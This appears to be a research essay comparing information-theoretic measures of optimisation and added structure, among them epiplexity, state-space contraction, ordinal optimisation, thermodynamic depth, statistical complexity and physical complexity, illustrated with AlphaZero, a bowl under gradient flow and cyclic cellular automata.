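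This is a plausible answer to the puzzle about AlphaZero, but it relies on an analogy with the automata, not on an estimate of AlphaZero's epiplexity. The closest measurement in the same paper uses chess games from the website Lichess. The researchers wrote out each game in two ways. In the first, the moves came before the final position, so a network could work out the position by playing through them. In the second, the final position came first, and the network had to infer the moves that led to it. The second version had higher epiplexity and higher time-bounded entropy, except at small computing budgets.

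They then fine-tuned a network of each kind on two new tasks. Both did about equally well at chess puzzles, but the network whose training examples began with positions was significantly better at judging which side was ahead. So the extra epiplexity seems to have come with a better understanding of positions. A simpler explanation for the advantage is that every example in the judging task also began with a position.

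Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a network has learned will be useful for any particular task. A similar limitation applies to a faster approximation to epiplexity, which Zhang and Levin proposed as something networks could be trained to increase. The approximation favours networks that spread information evenly across their internal representation of an image. *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) proves that two representations can have the same score even though a simple classifier can sort images perfectly using one and can only guess using the other. The proof applies to the approximation, not to epiplexity itself.

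One alternative is to count only information about something outside the system. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) distinguishes epiplexity as a program length from the mutual information between an agent's state and the hidden features of its environment. Copied coin tosses would score zero on the second measure unless they happened to record something about the environment. However, someone has to specify which hidden features count. The second measure also doesn't help with self-play in chess. The rules are fixed, so nothing about the environment is uncertain, and the mutual information between it and the weights is zero.

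### Conditioning on the optimiser

None of the scores so far subtracts the objective. Finzi and colleagues define a conditional version of epiplexity that might let us do so. For a fixed string d, S_T(Y|d) is the length of the best time-limited program for predicting Y when the program can read d without d counting towards its length. They suggest using it to find which new data would be most useful to an existing model. The application to optimisers below extends their definition and doesn't appear in their paper.

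Let d describe the objective and the optimiser, and let Y be a large collection of the optimiser's outputs. For AlphaZero, the procedure would be:

1. Put the rules of chess, the learning algorithm and its settings into d.
2. Have the trained network play many games against itself, with some randomness in its moves.
3. Choose a computing budget well below what the training used.
4. Find the program that gives the shortest total description of the games when d is available.

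The length of that program would measure the structure in AlphaZero's play that the observer couldn't work out from d in the time available. An untrained network should score close to zero, because its moves are nearly random and d already contains the rules.

We would use games instead of the weights because epiplexity requires a distribution. For a single fixed string, the total is about the same whether we store the string in the program or treat it as random, as in case B. A large collection of varied games avoids this problem.

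The score depends heavily on the observer's computing budget. An observer with enough computing power to repeat the training could use d to recreate the network and see how it plays, so the score would be almost zero. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) describes the same effect in simulations of financial markets. A risk model can learn a lot about crises from a simulator, but the epiplexity of the simulated prices can collapse if the model also has the simulator's code, unless the code takes longer to run than the budget allows.

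In case B of the toy process, conditioning on d would also help to locate the source of the 900 values, but only by showing whether they were in the material we chose to include in d. If they were part of the optimisation program, they would be in d, and the score would fall from about 900 bits to almost nothing. If they came from outside d, the score would stay the same.

A description of the objective also doesn't include everything needed to achieve it. The rules of chess define checkmate, but a strong player may need to understand king safety, and that understanding would count as surplus. We could try to exclude it by adding to d the weights of a separately trained network that plays equally well. The remaining surplus would be specific to the first network's play.

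Existing estimators can't yet handle any of this. A network that learns chess from game records can't read the source code of a training program and work out its consequences. It would have to learn the rules from the games, and the estimate would include them as structure. We could give the network the legal moves in every position, and perhaps the results of a short search. But a program could do more with d than that, so the estimate would probably still be too high.

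## What does the contraction of a system's possible states measure?

The measures so far all depend on something from outside the system, such as an objective, a baseline or a computing budget. Another approach is to start the system from many states and see whether it ends up in the same few. If it does, the shrinkage in its possible states might measure how much optimisation has taken place.

### Flint's optimising systems

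Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve from a broad set of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction, to a small set of target configurations, even when perturbed along the way. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone nudges it on the way down. A robot that carries a ball to a chosen spot on the floor also qualifies.

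Flint compares such systems by their robustness and their retargetability, among other things. Robustness depends on how many features of the system you can disturb, and how far, before it stops heading for the target. You can push the ball anywhere in the valley and it will still roll to the bottom. You can also move the robot's ball, but changing the wrong part of the robot's memory might stop the robot working. A system is retargetable to the extent that a microscopic change would give it a different target and leave it equally robust. Altering the few memory registers that store the location would make the robot take the ball somewhere else, but no change that small would make a ball settle halfway up a valley.

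This definition is attractive because nobody has to supply an objective. The target is wherever the system goes. We also don't have to separate the optimiser from the thing it optimises, which Flint thinks is impossible for some systems, such as a growing tree. The researcher Alex Altair sees this as an advantage over measures that compare the world with and without the optimiser. Those measures need a general way to draw a boundary around the optimiser and delete it.

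One reviewer of Flint's post objected that the perturbation condition is redundant, because a system that stays inside the basin must still head for the target. Without that condition, the definition is close to that of an attractor, a standard concept in dynamical systems theory (the study of systems whose state changes over time according to a fixed rule). Flint acknowledges the similarity.

The target also must be much smaller than the basin. Flint uses this condition to exclude the universe as a whole, which is heading for a nearly uniform gas. Almost all possible arrangements of matter are like that, so the target fills nearly the whole basin.

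### Counting the contraction in bits

A natural way to quantify "much smaller" is to compare volumes:

contraction = log₂ (volume of starting states / volume of target states)

If a ball can start anywhere in a valley 100 metres square and always ends up within a patch 1 metre square, the area has shrunk by a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 bits. If the patch is 1 centimetre square, the contraction is 26.6 bits. A single point has no area, so if the ball eventually stops at exactly the lowest point, the contraction is infinite. We therefore have to choose a precision or a stopping time. Flint also considers a finite time limit, but because an isolated system will eventually exhaust its power source and decay.

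For gradient descent, we can calculate the rate of contraction. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so a state x moves according to dx/dt = −∇L(x), where L is the loss. In a short time dt, each point moves from x to x − ∇L(x)dt. The matrix I − H dt describes how this movement stretches or squeezes a small region around x. Here I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The region's volume V is multiplied by the determinant of I − H dt, which is 1 − tr(H)dt if we ignore terms in dt². The trace, tr(H), is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. So

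d(ln V)/dt = −tr(H)

Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits:

d(log₂ V)/dt = −tr(H)/ln 2

For the bowl L = ½(x² + 3y²), the Hessian has 1 and 3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its trace is 4 and the volume shrinks by 4/ln 2 = 5.77 bits per unit time. We can check this by following a square of starting points with x and y between −1 and 1. After 2 units of time, its width shrinks by a factor of e² and its height by a factor of e⁶. Its area therefore falls from 4 to 0.0013, a contraction of 11.54 bits, which is twice 5.77.

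As the square contracts by those 11.54 bits, the average loss falls from 0.67 to 0.003. Over the next 2 units of time, the square contracts at the same rate, by another 11.54 bits, but the loss can fall by only another 0.003.

The loss can also fall while the volume grows. For the saddle-shaped loss L = ½(x² − 2y²), the trace is −1. Gradient flow reduces this loss from every starting point except the origin, but the volume expands by 1.44 bits per unit time.

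In a large network, much of the contraction may be unrelated to the task. Many training objectives, including AlphaZero's, penalise large weights. A penalty of c times the sum of the squared weights adds 2c to the trace for every weight. With 22 million weights and c = 0.0001, the penalty alone would contract the volume by about 6,300 bits per unit time, even if the network learned nothing from the games.

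The rate also depends on which coordinates we use. If we replace y in the first bowl with z = √3·y, the same loss becomes ½(x² + z²), and gradient flow in x and z contracts by only 2.89 bits per unit time.

### Where the lost volume goes

A closed mechanical system can't contract at all if we keep track of every detail. Liouville's theorem states that the volume of any set of its states stays constant, where a state gives the position and momentum of every particle. The proof is similar to the calculation for gradient flow. Each position q changes at the rate ∂E/∂p and each momentum p at the rate −∂E/∂q, where E is the total energy. The volume's proportional rate of change is the sum, over all the particles' coordinates, of

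∂/∂q(∂E/∂p) − ∂/∂p(∂E/∂q) = 0

Each sum is zero because the order of differentiation doesn't matter.

Daniel C explains in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) that the laws of physics are reversible at the microscopic level, so two different states of a closed system can never become the same state. This conflicts with the usual picture of optimisation, in which many starting states lead to the same result. Contraction is possible only in part of the system, and something elsewhere has to compensate for it.

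The set of possible states of a ball in a bowl contracts because of friction, which passes information about the ball's original motion to the molecules around it. Without friction, the ball would roll back and forth for ever. Suppose a ball moves along a line, and friction slows it at a rate of γ times its velocity. If the other forces on it depend only on its position, the volume of its possible positions and velocities shrinks by γ/ln 2 bits per unit time. This rate doesn't depend on the shape of the ground, so if γ is 0.1 per second, the contraction is 0.14 bits per second whether the ball is rolling into a bowl, over a bump or along a flat table.

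Daniel C lists three ways for an agent to reduce the entropy of something else, one of which is heat. Another is to measure the thing and store the result. For example, an agent could record ten coin tosses in a blank memory and then use the record to turn every coin heads up. The coins lose 10 bits of entropy, but the memory gains 10. The third is to use information the agent already has. If the record existed beforehand, the agent could turn every coin heads up without adding entropy to its memory. The joint entropy of the coins and the record would be 10 bits both before and after.

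Coarse-graining can also make a closed system appear to contract. Suppose a box holds 1,000 gas molecules and an observer records only how many are in the left half. The count could start anywhere from 0 to 1,000, but once the gas has mixed, it will be between 469 and 531 about 95% of the time. The size of this contraction depends on how much volume the observer assigns to each count. If every count has the same volume, 1,001 possibilities have shrunk to 63, a contraction of 4 bits. If each count's volume is the number of arrangements of molecules between the two halves that produce it, the contraction is only 0.07 bits, because about 95% of all arrangements give a count in that range.

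### A ball at the bottom of a bowl

The contraction of a system's possible states measures how much information about its starting state the system has lost. When a ball settles in a bowl, its possible states contract strongly, but it acquires no structure. Its final state is simpler than most of its starting states, and would be the same if the ball had started on the other side of the bowl.

People disagree about whether such a ball counts as an optimiser. *Robust Constraint* rejects Flint's definition as "way too lenient" because it includes a ball rolling downhill. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, accepts that attractors are optimisers but describes agents as the more interesting class. It also discusses a bottle cap, which greatly reduces the number of places the water in the bottle could go, although we wouldn't normally call the cap an optimiser.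 The disagreement matters little for measuring structure, because the ball's bits don't correspond to any structure under either definition.

Structure can also appear without contraction. In a reversible cellular automaton, every pattern has exactly one predecessor, so two patterns never merge. The contraction is always zero, even when a simple pattern develops into an intricate one.

Daniel C's version of the argument, which applies to individual states, makes the link with starting conditions clearer. The memory an agent needs to clear away a gas's disorder depends on the Kolmogorov complexity of the gas's original arrangement, so the agent needs to store very little if a short program can compute that arrangement. This quantity describes what the agent removed, not what it built. Statistical complexity, by contrast, counts the information about a system's past that helps to predict its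 future.

If the toy process can start from any string of 1,000 bits, its possible states contract from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁹⁰⁰ in case A, to one in case B and to 2¹²⁸ in case C.

| Measure | Case A: fresh random bits | Case B: same bits every run | Case C: pseudorandom bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction | 100 bits | 1,000 bits | 872 bits |

These scores equal the total divergence from the baseline because each process spreads its outputs evenly over a subset of equally likely strings. Case A shows that contraction measures forgetting minus any new noise. The process in case A replaces all 1,000 starting bits, but it fills 900 of the places with fresh coin tosses.

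The table also shows a drawback of inferring the target from the system's behaviour. In case B, the process always goes to a single string, so that string is the target and all 1,000 bits count as reaching it. We can measure contraction without an objective, but we then can't define a surplus, which here is the 900 bits beyond the 100 that the objective required.

Retargetability does distinguish the robot from the ball. We could measure it by counting the targets that small changes to the system would allow. If the robot can take its ball to any square centimetre of a floor 10 metres square, it has a million possible targets, so its memory must hold about 20 bits to specify one. The ball in the valley has only one target, so it holds zero bits. But a simple machine with a million settings would also score 20 bits, so this measures how precisely we can specify a target rather than how much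 structure the system uses to reach it.

### Moving up an ordering

Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) restores the objective by treating optimisation as movement up an ordering of states. In a crater, for example, the ordering could rank lower positions above higher ones.

Altair gives each state a score, called absolute optimisation, using the same formula as optimisation power. Relative optimisation is the final state's score minus the starting state's score. If eight states are equally likely, the fourth-best scores 1 bit and the best scores 3, so moving from the fourth-best to the best is 2 bits of relative optimisation. Subtracting the starting score means a process gets no credit for starting near the top. *Order-theoretic optimization* points out that the ordering alone couldn't show which of two systems is improving more.

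Relative optimisation has its own version of Liouville's theorem. In a closed, reversible system with a finite number of equally likely states, each step only rearranges the states, so the scores after the step are the same numbers in a different order. Relative optimisation therefore averages zero over all starting states, whatever ordering we choose, and the system can move up the ordering from some states only if it moves down from others.

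*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* notes that a gas spreading through a container counts as optimisation if the ordering ranks states by entropy. Measuring optimisation in bits makes this less of a problem. If every detailed arrangement is equally likely, about half of them rank at least as high as a typical mixed state, so the gas scores only about 1 bit. The critique also points out that we still have to choose when to stop measuring, and that there may be no natural choice if the system never settles down.

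A more serious problem, which also affects optimisation power, is that we could choose the ordering after seeing the result. Altair recognises this problem but considers it solved, and treats finding a system's target as a separate task in *Draft: Detecting optimization*. We could reasonably guard against it by subtracting the length of the ordering's shortest description from the score. In case B, an ordering that puts the exact output at the top would score 1,000 bits but take about 900 bits to describe. The remaining 100 bits match the original objective. The subtraction protects us from inventing an objective, but it also removes the surplus again.

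In *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), Altair also proposes subtracting the average relative optimisation over a set of starting conditions. A ball that starts at a typical point in a bowl would then score about zero, because it would also roll down from the other points. But a reliable robot would score about zero too if every starting condition in the set included the robot. To give the robot credit, we have to include conditions in which it is missing or broken, so we have to decide what the alternatives are.

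The same draft suggests a way to locate an optimiser, using a pattern in Conway's Game of Life that repeatedly emits travelling gliders. An experimenter would change one cell of the board, run it for 1,000 steps and count the gliders, then repeat this for each of the other cells. The cells where a change stops the gliders would roughly mark the optimiser's location. Altair had not run this experiment when he published the draft, and he notes that a change elsewhere could also stop the gliders by creating something that travels to the pattern and destroys it.

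### Freezing part of the system

A measure based on derivatives makes this kind of attribution more precise. *Mathematically Defined Optimization Captures a Lot of Useful Information* describes the world as a causal network, in which each variable depends on earlier ones. Choose a past variable p, a future variable f and a part of the network A. Then compare how much a tiny change in p affects f when A can respond and when A is frozen at its original values:

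Op(A; p, f) = −log₂ [ (df/dp with A free to respond) / (df/dp with A frozen) ]

Suppose a 1°C rise in outdoor temperature would warm a room by 0.8°C if the heater ran at constant power, but by only 0.1°C if a thermostat controlled it. The ratio is 1/8, so the thermostat scores 3 bits. Thicker walls that halved both figures wouldn't change the score, because insulation reduces the effect of the weather whether or not the thermostat responds.

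This measure needs no ordering or probability distribution, and it assigns the bits to a particular part of the system. We still have to choose A, p and f. The derivatives also describe only tiny changes, so a thermostat would get the same 3 bits even if a slightly colder day would push its heater to full power and leave it unable to respond to any more cold.

The measure doesn't exclude the ball in the bowl either. In the bowl L = ½(x² + 3y²), let p be the starting value of x, f its value 2 units of time later, and A the slope's effect on x. A small difference in the starting position would stay the same size if A were frozen, but it shrinks by a factor of e² when A is free, so the slope scores 2.89 bits. The same calculation for y gives 8.66 bits, for a total of 11.54 bits, which is the contraction we found for the whole bowl. As with contraction, the score depends only on how much of a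 disturbance disappears, so the thermostat would score 3 bits whether its controller was a strip of metal that bends with the heat or a neural network with millions of weights.

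## Can added structure be measured by what prediction requires?

Contraction measures how much information a system has lost about its starting state. In *Complexity as Thermodynamic Depth* (1988), Seth Lloyd and Heinz Pagels used a similar quantity to measure complexity. They argued that an object's complexity must depend on the process that produced it, and should reflect how hard the object is to put together. The rival approach, statistical complexity, is based on what is needed to predict a system's future.

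### The history behind a state

The thermodynamic depth of a system is the information needed to identify the history that led to its present state, for someone who already knows that state. If S₀ is the present state and we look back over n earlier ones, then

D(n) = H(S₋ₙ, …, S₋₁ | S₀)

where the bar means that we count only the entropy that remains once we know S₀. Take the ball that can start anywhere in a valley 100 metres square and ends up in a patch 1 metre square. If we record only which square metre it starts in, the depth of its final state is 13.3 bits, the same as the contraction.

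*Natural Complexity, Computational Complexity and Depth* (2011) describes depth in this sense as a measure based on entropy. This measure has little to do with Bennett's logical depth, which is based on computation.

Lloyd and Pagels wanted a measure that would be small for both completely random and completely ordered systems. They argued that a gas at equilibrium and a salt crystal are shallow, while a protein complex that assembles itself is deep. *Complexity Measures* quotes the physicist Rolf Landauer, who called the proposal one of the few in the field that was "not conspicuously vacuous".

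Crutchfield and Shalizi (1998), in *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States*, showed that the formula doesn't do what Lloyd and Pagels wanted. Depth is the entropy of the whole sequence minus the entropy of the present state, so looking one step further back raises it by

D(n) − D(n−1) = H(n + 1 successive states) − H(n successive states)

In a stationary process, whose probabilities don't change over time, the entropy of a sequence depends only on its length. The right-hand side is therefore also the uncertainty about the next state, given the n states before it. As n grows, this uncertainty approaches the entropy rate, which is the new randomness the process produces at each step. So depth grows fastest for the most random processes.

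The first example is a system with three states, A, B and C, that moves to any of the three with equal probability at every step. Its depth grows by log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits a step. After 1,000 steps, the system is 1,585 bits deep, although it has only made 1,000 random moves.

Depth also depends on how finely we divide the states. A system described as having only one state has no depth. If we split that state into eight equally likely duplicates, we add log₂ 8 = 3 bits for every step of history. With n duplicates we add log₂ n bits per step, so we can make the depth as large as we like. Choosing the description with the smallest depth doesn't solve this, because lumping everything into a single state always gives zero.

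Crutchfield and Shalizi conclude that Lloyd and Pagels got the results they wanted by choosing convenient states for each example. Lloyd and Pagels recognised that a bad choice of states could make even a gas at equilibrium look deep, but they gave no procedure for choosing well.

### Keeping only what helps to predict

The remedy that Crutchfield and Shalizi propose is to let prediction choose the states. Two past histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next, however far ahead we look. The statistical complexity of the process is the entropy of its causal states:

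C = Σ p log₂(1/p)

where p is the fraction of the time that the process spends in each one.

*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) gives the example of a process that produces a sequence of 0s and 1s. After a 1, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a 0, it is always 1.

To find the causal states, we ask which pasts lead to different futures. Any past that ends in 1 leaves the next symbol to a coin toss, and any past that ends in 0 guarantees a 1. Nothing earlier makes a difference, so there are two causal states. Half of the 1s lead to a 0, and a 0 never follows another 0, so there are half as many 0s as 1s. The process therefore spends 2/3 of its time in one state and 1/3 in the other, and

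C = (2/3) log₂(3/2) + (1/3) log₂ 3 = 0.918 bits

We can compare this with the growth in depth, taking the symbols themselves as the states:

| Process | Growth in depth per step | Statistical complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Fair coin tosses | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0 and 1 alternating | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| No two 0s in a row | 0.67 bits | 0.918 bits |

A fair coin has only one causal state, because past tosses don't help predict the next one. The three-state chain also reduces to a single causal state, so its statistical complexity is zero. A ball at rest in a bowl has zero statistical complexity too, because its future is the same however it got there.

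Orderly processes don't always have low statistical complexity. A clock that repeats a cycle of a million different positions has a statistical complexity of log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, because we have to remember where it is in the cycle to predict what it does next.

The memory needed to predict a process, called its statistical complexity, can also be larger than the amount of information the past gives about the future. In the example, knowing the last symbol reduces the entropy of the next one from 0.918 bits to 0.667 bits on average. The past therefore gives only 0.25 bits of information about the future, but we need 0.918 bits of memory to use it. *Time's Barbed Arrow* (Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney, 2009) explains why these two quantities differ in general.

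### Why the causal states are unique

In statistics, a summary of data is a sufficient statistic if it predicts as well as the full data. A sufficient statistic is minimal if we can calculate it from any other sufficient statistic, so it contains nothing unnecessary. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) show that the causal states are the smallest representation of a process that still predicts it accurately, and also prove results about their uniqueness.

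The argument has three steps:

1. The causal state is sufficient because all the pasts in it give the same probabilities for the future. Knowing which of those pasts occurred wouldn't improve the prediction.

2. It is also minimal. Suppose that another summary predicts equally well. It can't group together two pasts with different futures, since that would make its predictions worse. Each of its groups must therefore lie inside a single causal state, which means that we can work out the causal state from the summary. Applying a function can't increase entropy, so the causal states have no more entropy than the summary.

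3. If the other summary is minimal too, we can also work it out from the causal state. Each then determines the other, so they are the same groups of pasts with different names.

In the process without consecutive 0s, for example, we could remember the last two symbols instead of one. The pairs 01, 10 and 11 are equally common, so this takes log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, but our predictions are no better than they were with 0.918 bits.

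This removes the freedom that made depth arbitrary. Splitting a state into duplicates doesn't raise the score, because duplicates have the same future and so belong to the same causal state. Lumping causal states together lowers the score but makes predictions worse. The score still depends on which variables the analyst chooses to observe. In Crutchfield and Shalizi's last example, a chaotic equation scores 0 bits with one two-valued instrument and 2.71 bits with another.

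### Memory is only part of the structure

To score the toy process, we have to turn it into a continuing stream of bits. We can join its outputs end to end, so that each block of 1,000 bits comes from a new run, and predict the stream one bit at a time.

| Measure | Case A: fresh random bits | Case B: same bits every run | Case C: pseudorandom bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in depth per output | 900 bits | 0 bits | 128 bits |
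| Statistical complexity | About 10 bits | About 10 bits | About 109 bits |

In all three cases, the observer must track the position in the block, which takes log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits. Case A needs nothing else, since its random bits don't help predict later ones. In case C, an observer with unlimited computing power can identify the seed after about 128 pseudorandom bits, and should then remember it until near the end of the block. This adds about 99 bits on average. An observer with ordinary computing power would score case C the same as case A.

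Predicting case B also requires only the position in the block. Its 900 arbitrary values don't add to the statistical complexity because they are the same every time, so they belong to the prediction rule. Statistical complexity measures how much we have to remember about the past when we already know the rule. Unlike epiplexity, it doesn't measure how long the rule is.

For a trained network, much of the interesting structure is probably in the rule. Suppose AlphaZero played endless games against itself. To predict its moves as well as possible, we would need its weights and information about the current game, mainly the position on the board. The weights are fixed, so they would add nothing to the statistical complexity. Predicting an untrained network's games would take much the same kind of memory, and possibly more of it, because random play reaches a wider variety of positions. AlphaZero's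 concept of king safety could therefore make its play much better without raising the statistical complexity.

### Spirals in a cellular automaton

Statistical complexity describes a process at a particular stage, but we can track how that complexity changes. *Quantifying Self-Organization with Optimal Predictors* (Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger, 2004) defines self-organisation as a rise in statistical complexity that is at least partly due to causes within the system.

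They prefer this to the older idea that a system organises itself when its entropy falls. A magnet at low temperature has very low entropy but no obvious organisation. Living things are highly organised but have plenty of entropy, and some biological structures form because doing so increases entropy.

In *Complexity and Information*, Gershenson and Fernández (2012) nevertheless propose a measure of the older kind, which subtracts the information in a system's output from the information in its input. In the toy process, with a random string as the input, the measure gives the same scores as contraction. It also depends on scale. The string 1010101010 has the maximum information if we read it one symbol at a time, but none if we read it in pairs, because every pair is 10. Gershenson and Fernández acknowledge that the same system can count as organising or disorganising itself, depending on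 how we divide its states.

Shalizi and colleagues tested their definition on cyclic cellular automata, simple models of chemical waves. Each cell on a square grid has one of four colours, arranged in a cycle. A cell changes to the next colour in the cycle if at least T of its eight neighbours have that colour. The researchers used a grid of 300 × 300 cells with edges that wrap around, gave every cell a random starting colour, and ran the automaton 30 times for each threshold T from 1 to 4.

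A grid this size has far too many possible states to treat as a single process, so they calculated the statistical complexity around a typical cell. A cell's past light cone consists of everything earlier that could have influenced it, and its future light cone of everything later that it could influence. (The name comes from relativity, where nothing can travel faster than light.) They estimated the complexity at each time step as follows:

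1. Record the colours in the past and future light cones of every cell.
2. For each pattern in a past cone, estimate how often each future pattern follows it.
3. Group the past patterns whose futures don't differ significantly, using a statistical test at the 5% level. These groups are the estimated causal states.
4. Calculate the entropy of the groups from how common each one is.

The cones extended only one step into the past and one into the future, but longer ones gave the same causal states. Treating cells separately loses no predictive power in principle. Shalizi and Shalizi (2003) point out in *Quantifying Self-Organization in Cyclic Cellular Automata* that the causal states of all the cells together are enough to predict the whole grid as well as possible.

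The researchers had already judged the patterns by eye. They considered spirals the most organised, followed by turbulence and then solid blocks, but couldn't decide whether the blocks were more organised than local oscillations. The measured complexity agreed with them:

| Threshold T | Long-run behaviour | Rank by statistical complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each cell cycles through the colours, without large patterns | 4 |
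| 2 | Spiral waves spread over the whole grid | 1 |
| 3 | Waves form, collide and break up ("turbulence") | 2 |
| 4 | Cells settle into fixed blocks of solid colour | 3 |

In every case, complexity started near zero and climbed to a plateau. With T = 3, it then fell slightly. Shalizi and colleagues attribute this fall to spirals breaking up and leaving debris that stopped others from forming. The results of an earlier version of the experiment, with 10 runs on a 100 × 100 grid, also matched their visual judgements.

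The ranking is more trustworthy than the number of bits. A past cone one step deep contains nine cells, so it can have 4⁹ = 262,144 patterns, almost three times the number of cells on the grid. Many patterns will therefore appear once or never, which is too rarely to estimate their futures well. Shalizi and colleagues report that the long-run complexity rose towards a limit as the grid grew, partly because their estimates are too low when data are scarce.

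The measure also counts noise that lasts. If we gave every cell a random colour and never changed it, we could predict each cell's future colour from its past. With four equally common colours, the statistical complexity would then be at least 2 bits per cell. If we drew new colours at every step, it would be zero. Shalizi and Shalizi describe the final grid at T = 4, with its solid blocks, as only slightly different from the random grid it started as, so part of its score must come from random colours that never changed.

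Even so, the experiment shows that statistical complexity can rise without any optimisation, since nothing in these automata selects for spirals. Without a neutral control, a rise in an evolving population would therefore be weak evidence that selection caused it.

### When the system has an input

By definition, self-organisation requires some of the rise in complexity to come from within the system. This is easy to establish for an isolated automaton, or for a chemical mixture whose only input is the random motion of its molecules. For systems with structured input, Shalizi and colleagues admit that they "need, but lack" a way to determine how much of the rise the input caused.

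An objective is a structured input, since it influences every step of gradient descent and every generation of natural selection. The definition therefore doesn't cover the processes we most want to measure.

Shalizi and colleagues suggest treating the problem as causal inference, as in a medical trial, with the input as the treatment and the rise in complexity as the response. This is practical for computer simulations because we can run them with and without the input as often as we like. Comparing the runs would show how much the input affects the rise in complexity on average.

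But these differences needn't add up to the total. Suppose that a population of evolving programs gains 6 bits of complexity. If we replace the objective with random scores, it gains only 1 bit. If we keep the objective but prevent mutation, it gains nothing. Removing the objective therefore reduces the gain by 5 bits and removing mutation reduces it by 6, which adds up to 11 bits rather than 6. We could average each factor's effect over the two orders in which the objective and mutation might be introduced, and so attribute 2.5 bits to the objective and 3.5 to mutation. That is a reasonable convention, but the experimental results don't require it.

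They also suggest replacing the input with statistically similar noise and seeing how much the rise changes. Here they cite *Collective-Induced Computation* (Delgado and Solé, 1996), which uses statistical complexity to study how a group of interacting units affects what each unit can compute. The rest of the group is a structured input to each unit.

The difficulty is deciding what "statistically similar" means. Suppose the input is a sequence without consecutive 0s, in which a third of the symbols are 0s. We could replace it with independent symbols in the same proportions to learn what difference their order makes. But if we also preserved how often each pair of symbols occurs, the most random sequence we could use would be another sample of the original process, with all its structure, and the comparison would show no effect.

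For an objective, shuffling the scores among the candidates is a sensible choice. This keeps the spread of scores, and so the strength of selection, but removes any connection between a candidate's score and its merits.

Neither suggestion separates the surplus from what the objective required. If we trained AlphaZero with random results for its games, it wouldn't learn to win, and it probably wouldn't develop a concept of king safety. The comparison would therefore attribute both the ability to win and the concept to the objective. To find the surplus, we would need to subtract the least complexity that any equally strong player could have, much as excess divergence subtracts the required change.

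### Later approaches

Some later work deliberately ignores where a system's organisation comes from. *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013) proposes a measure of self-organisation that is high for any orderly system, including one whose order comes from its environment. It compares this to measuring temperature, which doesn't depend on whether the heat came from a flame or a chemical reaction. The comparison is fair if we want to know how organised a system is, but to know what an optimiser added, we also need to know where the organisation came from.

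Other work avoids structured input. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Self-Organisation* (2018) counts a system as self-organising only if it has no external guidance. In *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems*, Cisneros (2022) looks for cellular automata that become more complex without any input, and considers learning with an objective only at the end.

Prokopenko, Boschetti and Ryan (2009), in *An Information-Theoretic Primer on Complexity, Self-Organisation and Emergence*, do offer a test for systems with structured input. They say that a system organises itself if the statistical complexity of the outside influence is less than the complexity the system gains:

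C(influence) < C(system afterwards) − C(system before)

If a system merely copies an input of 10 bits, it gains 10 bits and fails the test, which seems right. However, the test compares the two amounts regardless of whether one caused the other. A system that gains 2 bits near a signal with a complexity of 3 bits fails, even if the signal had no effect on it. The test also misses the influence of unchanging rules, because an unchanging rule has a statistical complexity of zero, no matter how long it takes to write down. The rules of chess would therefore count as no influence, and everything they helped to produce would be attributed to the player under the test.

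One of Prokopenko and colleagues' examples shows that the result also depends on when we start measuring. A snake-like robot is made of separate segments, with no central controller. As it begins to move across the ground, its segments become better coordinated, and their past gives more information about their future. The coordination breaks down when the robot meets an obstacle and returns once it gets past. This looks like self-organisation if we measure only a single journey. But a genetic programming algorithm, which imitates natural selection, had already produced the rules that the segments follow. If we started measuring before that algorithm ran, the algorithm's objective would be part of the input.

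Barnett and Crutchfield extend causal states to systems that turn one sequence into another. They group together the joint pasts of input and output that give the same probabilities for future outputs, whatever the future inputs are. The entropy of these groups measures the memory in the transformation. Suppose the input is the sequence without consecutive 0s. If a device copies each symbol immediately, its output has a statistical complexity of 0.918 bits, but the device scores zero because it needs no memory. A device that delays each symbol by one step has to store the symbol, so it scores 0.918 bits. The same delaying device would score zero if the input were all 1s.

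This cleanly separates a device that passes structure on from one that has to store something. But the theory covers transformations that stay the same over time, whereas training changes the system that receives the input. It also relies on the input varying, but an objective usually stays fixed throughout a run.

We could vary the objective by training many systems, each on a different one, and treat the objective as the input and the finished system as the output. If the 900 values in case B came from the optimisation program, they would be the same for every objective, and we would know that the objective hadn't supplied them. If a feature changed with the objective, as king safety presumably would if we replaced chess with Go, we would still need to compare equally strong players to find out whether the objective required it.

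## What has been measured in evolving populations?

A population contains many slightly different versions of the same genome, all of which have survived in the same environment. If every member has the same letter at a position, changing it is probably harmful, whereas a letter that varies freely probably doesn't matter. The physicist Christoph Adami based a measure of complexity on this observation and applied it to evolving computer programs, which researchers can rerun as often as they like under different objectives.

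### Physical complexity

Physical complexity, which Adami and Cerf introduced in *Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences* (2000), is the amount of information that a genome stores about its environment. The usual estimate is the most entropy that the sequence could have, minus the entropy that it does have:

C = ℓ log₂ D − Σ H(i)

Here ℓ is the length of the genome, D is the number of letters in its alphabet, and H(i) is the entropy of the letters at site i across the population. DNA has four letters, so each site can have up to 2 bits of entropy. The table shows a genome with four sites.

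| Site | Letters across the population | Entropy | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always A | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| 2 | C or T, equally often | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 3 | All four, equally often | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| 4 | Always G | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The physical complexity is 8 − 3 = 5 bits.

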